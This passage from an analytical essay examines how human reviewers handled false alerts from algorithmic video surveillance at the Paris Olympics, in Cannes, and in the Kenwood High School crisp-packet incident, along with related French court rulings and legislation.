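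SNCF considered only 21 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics relevant, or 8 per cent. Of the rest, 168 were technically false, mostly because the software had mistaken station furniture for luggage, and 81 correctly detected objects that turned out to be cleaning equipment. Staff could immediately tell a cleaner's bucket from a suspicious package because they understood why it was there, which the software had no way to do.

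RATP's reviewers sat in a separate room and examined every alert. If they thought there might be a real risk, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. The figures below are for the Olympics.

| | Correct | False | Relevant to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Too many people | 305 | 41 | 1 |
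| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 14 |

Reviewers therefore passed on fewer than one in a hundred of the 2,085 alerts. The other correct alerts were not necessarily trivial. RATP says few were passed on because the exceptional number of staff in its stations were often already dealing with what the software had detected. A heavy police presence had the same effect elsewhere. The Games were the reason for the trial, but the extra staff and police made them a poor setting for it.

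These reviewers are a counterexample to the fifth step of the argument, because they could learn facts $z$ that were not in $x$, the clip that triggered the alert. They checked neighbouring cameras, which could show the owner of a suitcase standing just outside the first picture. When in doubt, they worked in pairs and consulted the control room. At Vaires-sur-Marne, where the police were guarding a large uninhabited island near the rowing events, officers could send a drone or a bicycle patrol to see who had set off an alert.

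The reviewers had less help understanding the software. An alert named the type of event but did not mark the person or object on the image, so staff had to search the picture for the cause. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced by the machine. One SNCF reviewer said that false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them.

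### Two alerts a minute

In Cannes, the review nearly collapsed. During the film festival in May 2024, the software produced 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras in 13 days. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time. This works out at

$$\frac{37{,}194}{13 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 2$$

alerts a minute, day and night. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them and never got to the other 11,555. None of those they examined required anyone to go to the scene.

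More context can't help an officer who has only thirty seconds for each clip. The city later raised the thresholds, chose lower-mounted cameras and worked more closely with the supplier. Officers who had been discouraged by the festival were much happier with the system by the Christmas market.

Raising a threshold can also make a system miss real events, and these errors are harder to see. RATP set its system to react only to very fast crowd movements, and it raised no such alerts during the Olympics. SNCF reported that all its overcrowding alerts were correct, but there were only five. Measuring how many real events such a cautious system misses requires counting the events that produced no alert, which the operators rarely did. SNCF compared the alerts with incidents that staff had reported through other channels, and found none that its software should have detected. The Paris police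 did no such tests. On one visit to Vaires, the committee learned that the software had detected two police patrols entering the area, and asked whether there had been any others. Nobody had checked, but the police then did and found that there had been only two. The committee had wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag on a platform, to see whether the software detected them.

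The sixth step of the argument is therefore partly right about this trial. Reviewers could catch false alarms, but they could not discover what the software had missed. A few hours of staged tests would have given them some idea of what it missed, as TfL's staff showed at Willesden Green. The weakness was therefore in how the operators organised the trial, not in human oversight as such.

### From alert to intervention

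Very few alerts led to interventions that would not have happened anyway. The Paris police counted one such intervention, for an intruder at Vaires. SNCF counted four during the Games (three for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object) and three in earlier tests. RATP's reviewers referred 62 cases to the control room, and staff intervened in some of them. RATP also halved its response time, measured from the alert.

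An alert was useful only if somebody was close enough to respond. If a man crosses the tracks and the nearest guard is several minutes away, even a correct alert doesn't help. SNCF therefore did not use the software in stations where it had nobody who could get there in time.

During the Games, fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights in a row, and it seemed that a person was responsible. The police considered using the software to detect anyone who approached the spot, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers watched the ordinary camera footage instead and saw that a stone marten was damaging the cables. An alert for a line crossed at night might have shown them when something approached, but not that it was a marten.

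In November 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, gave one answer to what reviewers should do when a record fits two accounts. Its ruling concerned parking charges that rely on automatic location devices. If a driver disputes where the car was, officials must check the photographs. If the photographs don't settle the question, officials must accept any appeal that the driver supports with a good enough argument.

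### What happened after the trial

The committee found no breach of the law or of civil liberties, but warned against people becoming used to this kind of surveillance. It took no position on whether the trial should continue. Most of the staff who used the software wanted more of it. Workers at RATP and SNCF asked for it to detect fights, violence and damage to property, and one hoped it could identify unlicensed street sellers. The committee called detecting fights a delicate question because it would require analysing behaviour.

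In June 2024 a judge of France's Conseil d'État rejected a request from Veesion, whose software looks for suspicious gestures, to suspend the data protection authority's finding that the software did not comply with the rules. The company could not rely on the law on the Olympic trial, because that law covered only the safety of large events.

Parliament has since moved towards wider use. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics included an article that would extend the trial by two years. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the article, but deputies rejected the amendment in December 2025. Negotiators from both chambers then agreed on a text that kept the extension and added more ethical support for the staff involved, according to the Sénat's record of their meeting. In the summer of 2026, the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of a broader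 security law known as RIPOST. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that opposes the law, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

In France, bad alerts mostly wasted people's time. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police pointed guns at a schoolboy after a false alert in October 2025, even though reviewers had correctly decided that there was no gun.

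The county's schools use a system called Omnilert, which searches images from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained staff in the district's safety department immediately review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nothing further is supposed to happen if they cancel it.

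Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating Doritos with friends outside the school after football practice. He put the empty bag in his pocket, and some minutes later several police officers arrived, The Baltimore Banner reports. They ordered him to the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag. He said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to ABC 17 News. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that the company attributed the mistake to the lighting, the bag's colours and the way he was holding it.

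The safety department had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the school's principal didn't know this, and her response to the original alert brought in the local police. The procedure was designed as if the police would hear about an alert only through the reviewers, but they could also hear about it through the principal, even after it was cancelled.

The description of the event also changed between the alert and the police response. Omnilert's alerts describe objects, not individuals, but the police said they were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Only the supposed gun had made Allen look suspicious in the image. An uncertain statement about an object's shape had become a thick description of a person, which the officers had good reason to take seriously. Even so, their body camera footage shows some of them doubting the alert once they arrived,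 according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

The company and the school district both said the technology had worked, which is defensible if "the technology" means software that produces possible matches for people to check. Guns at schools are so rare that most alerts from any such software are likely to be false. If each of 7,000 cameras raised one false alert every ten years, and one real gun a year came into view and was detected, there would be about 700 false alerts for every real one. A county that accepts those odds is relying almost entirely on its reviewers, and therefore on everyone hearing what the reviewers decide.

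The county's response suggests that officials saw the problem similarly. According to The Baltimore Banner, Julian Jones, a local councillor and former fire chief, said there are usually "multiple failure points" when something goes badly wrong, and the district announced that it would retrain its staff.

The table compares this case with two from France by what the people who checked the alert knew.

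| Alert | What the people checking it knew | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner's bucket in a French station, which the software called an abandoned object | What cleaning equipment looks like and why it is there | In missing context, which the staff could supply |
| A blunt sword at the Cannes Christmas market, which the software called a weapon | Only what the camera showed, until officers went there and learned that it was a fairground prize | In missing context; the officers were right to go and look |
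| A crisp packet at Kenwood High School, which the software called a gun | Enough to see that it was not a gun | First in the label, then in what people did with the alert |

Of the three cases, the sword is the closest to those that worry philosophers. It looked like a weapon, and a reviewer with only the video might never have been sure. The officers found out by walking over, which gave them information that no camera had. The police at Kenwood also found out in person, but the alert had already been correctly cancelled and they arrived without knowing that. Allen needed the cancellation to reach everyone who had received the alert, and more context for the reviewers would not have helped him.
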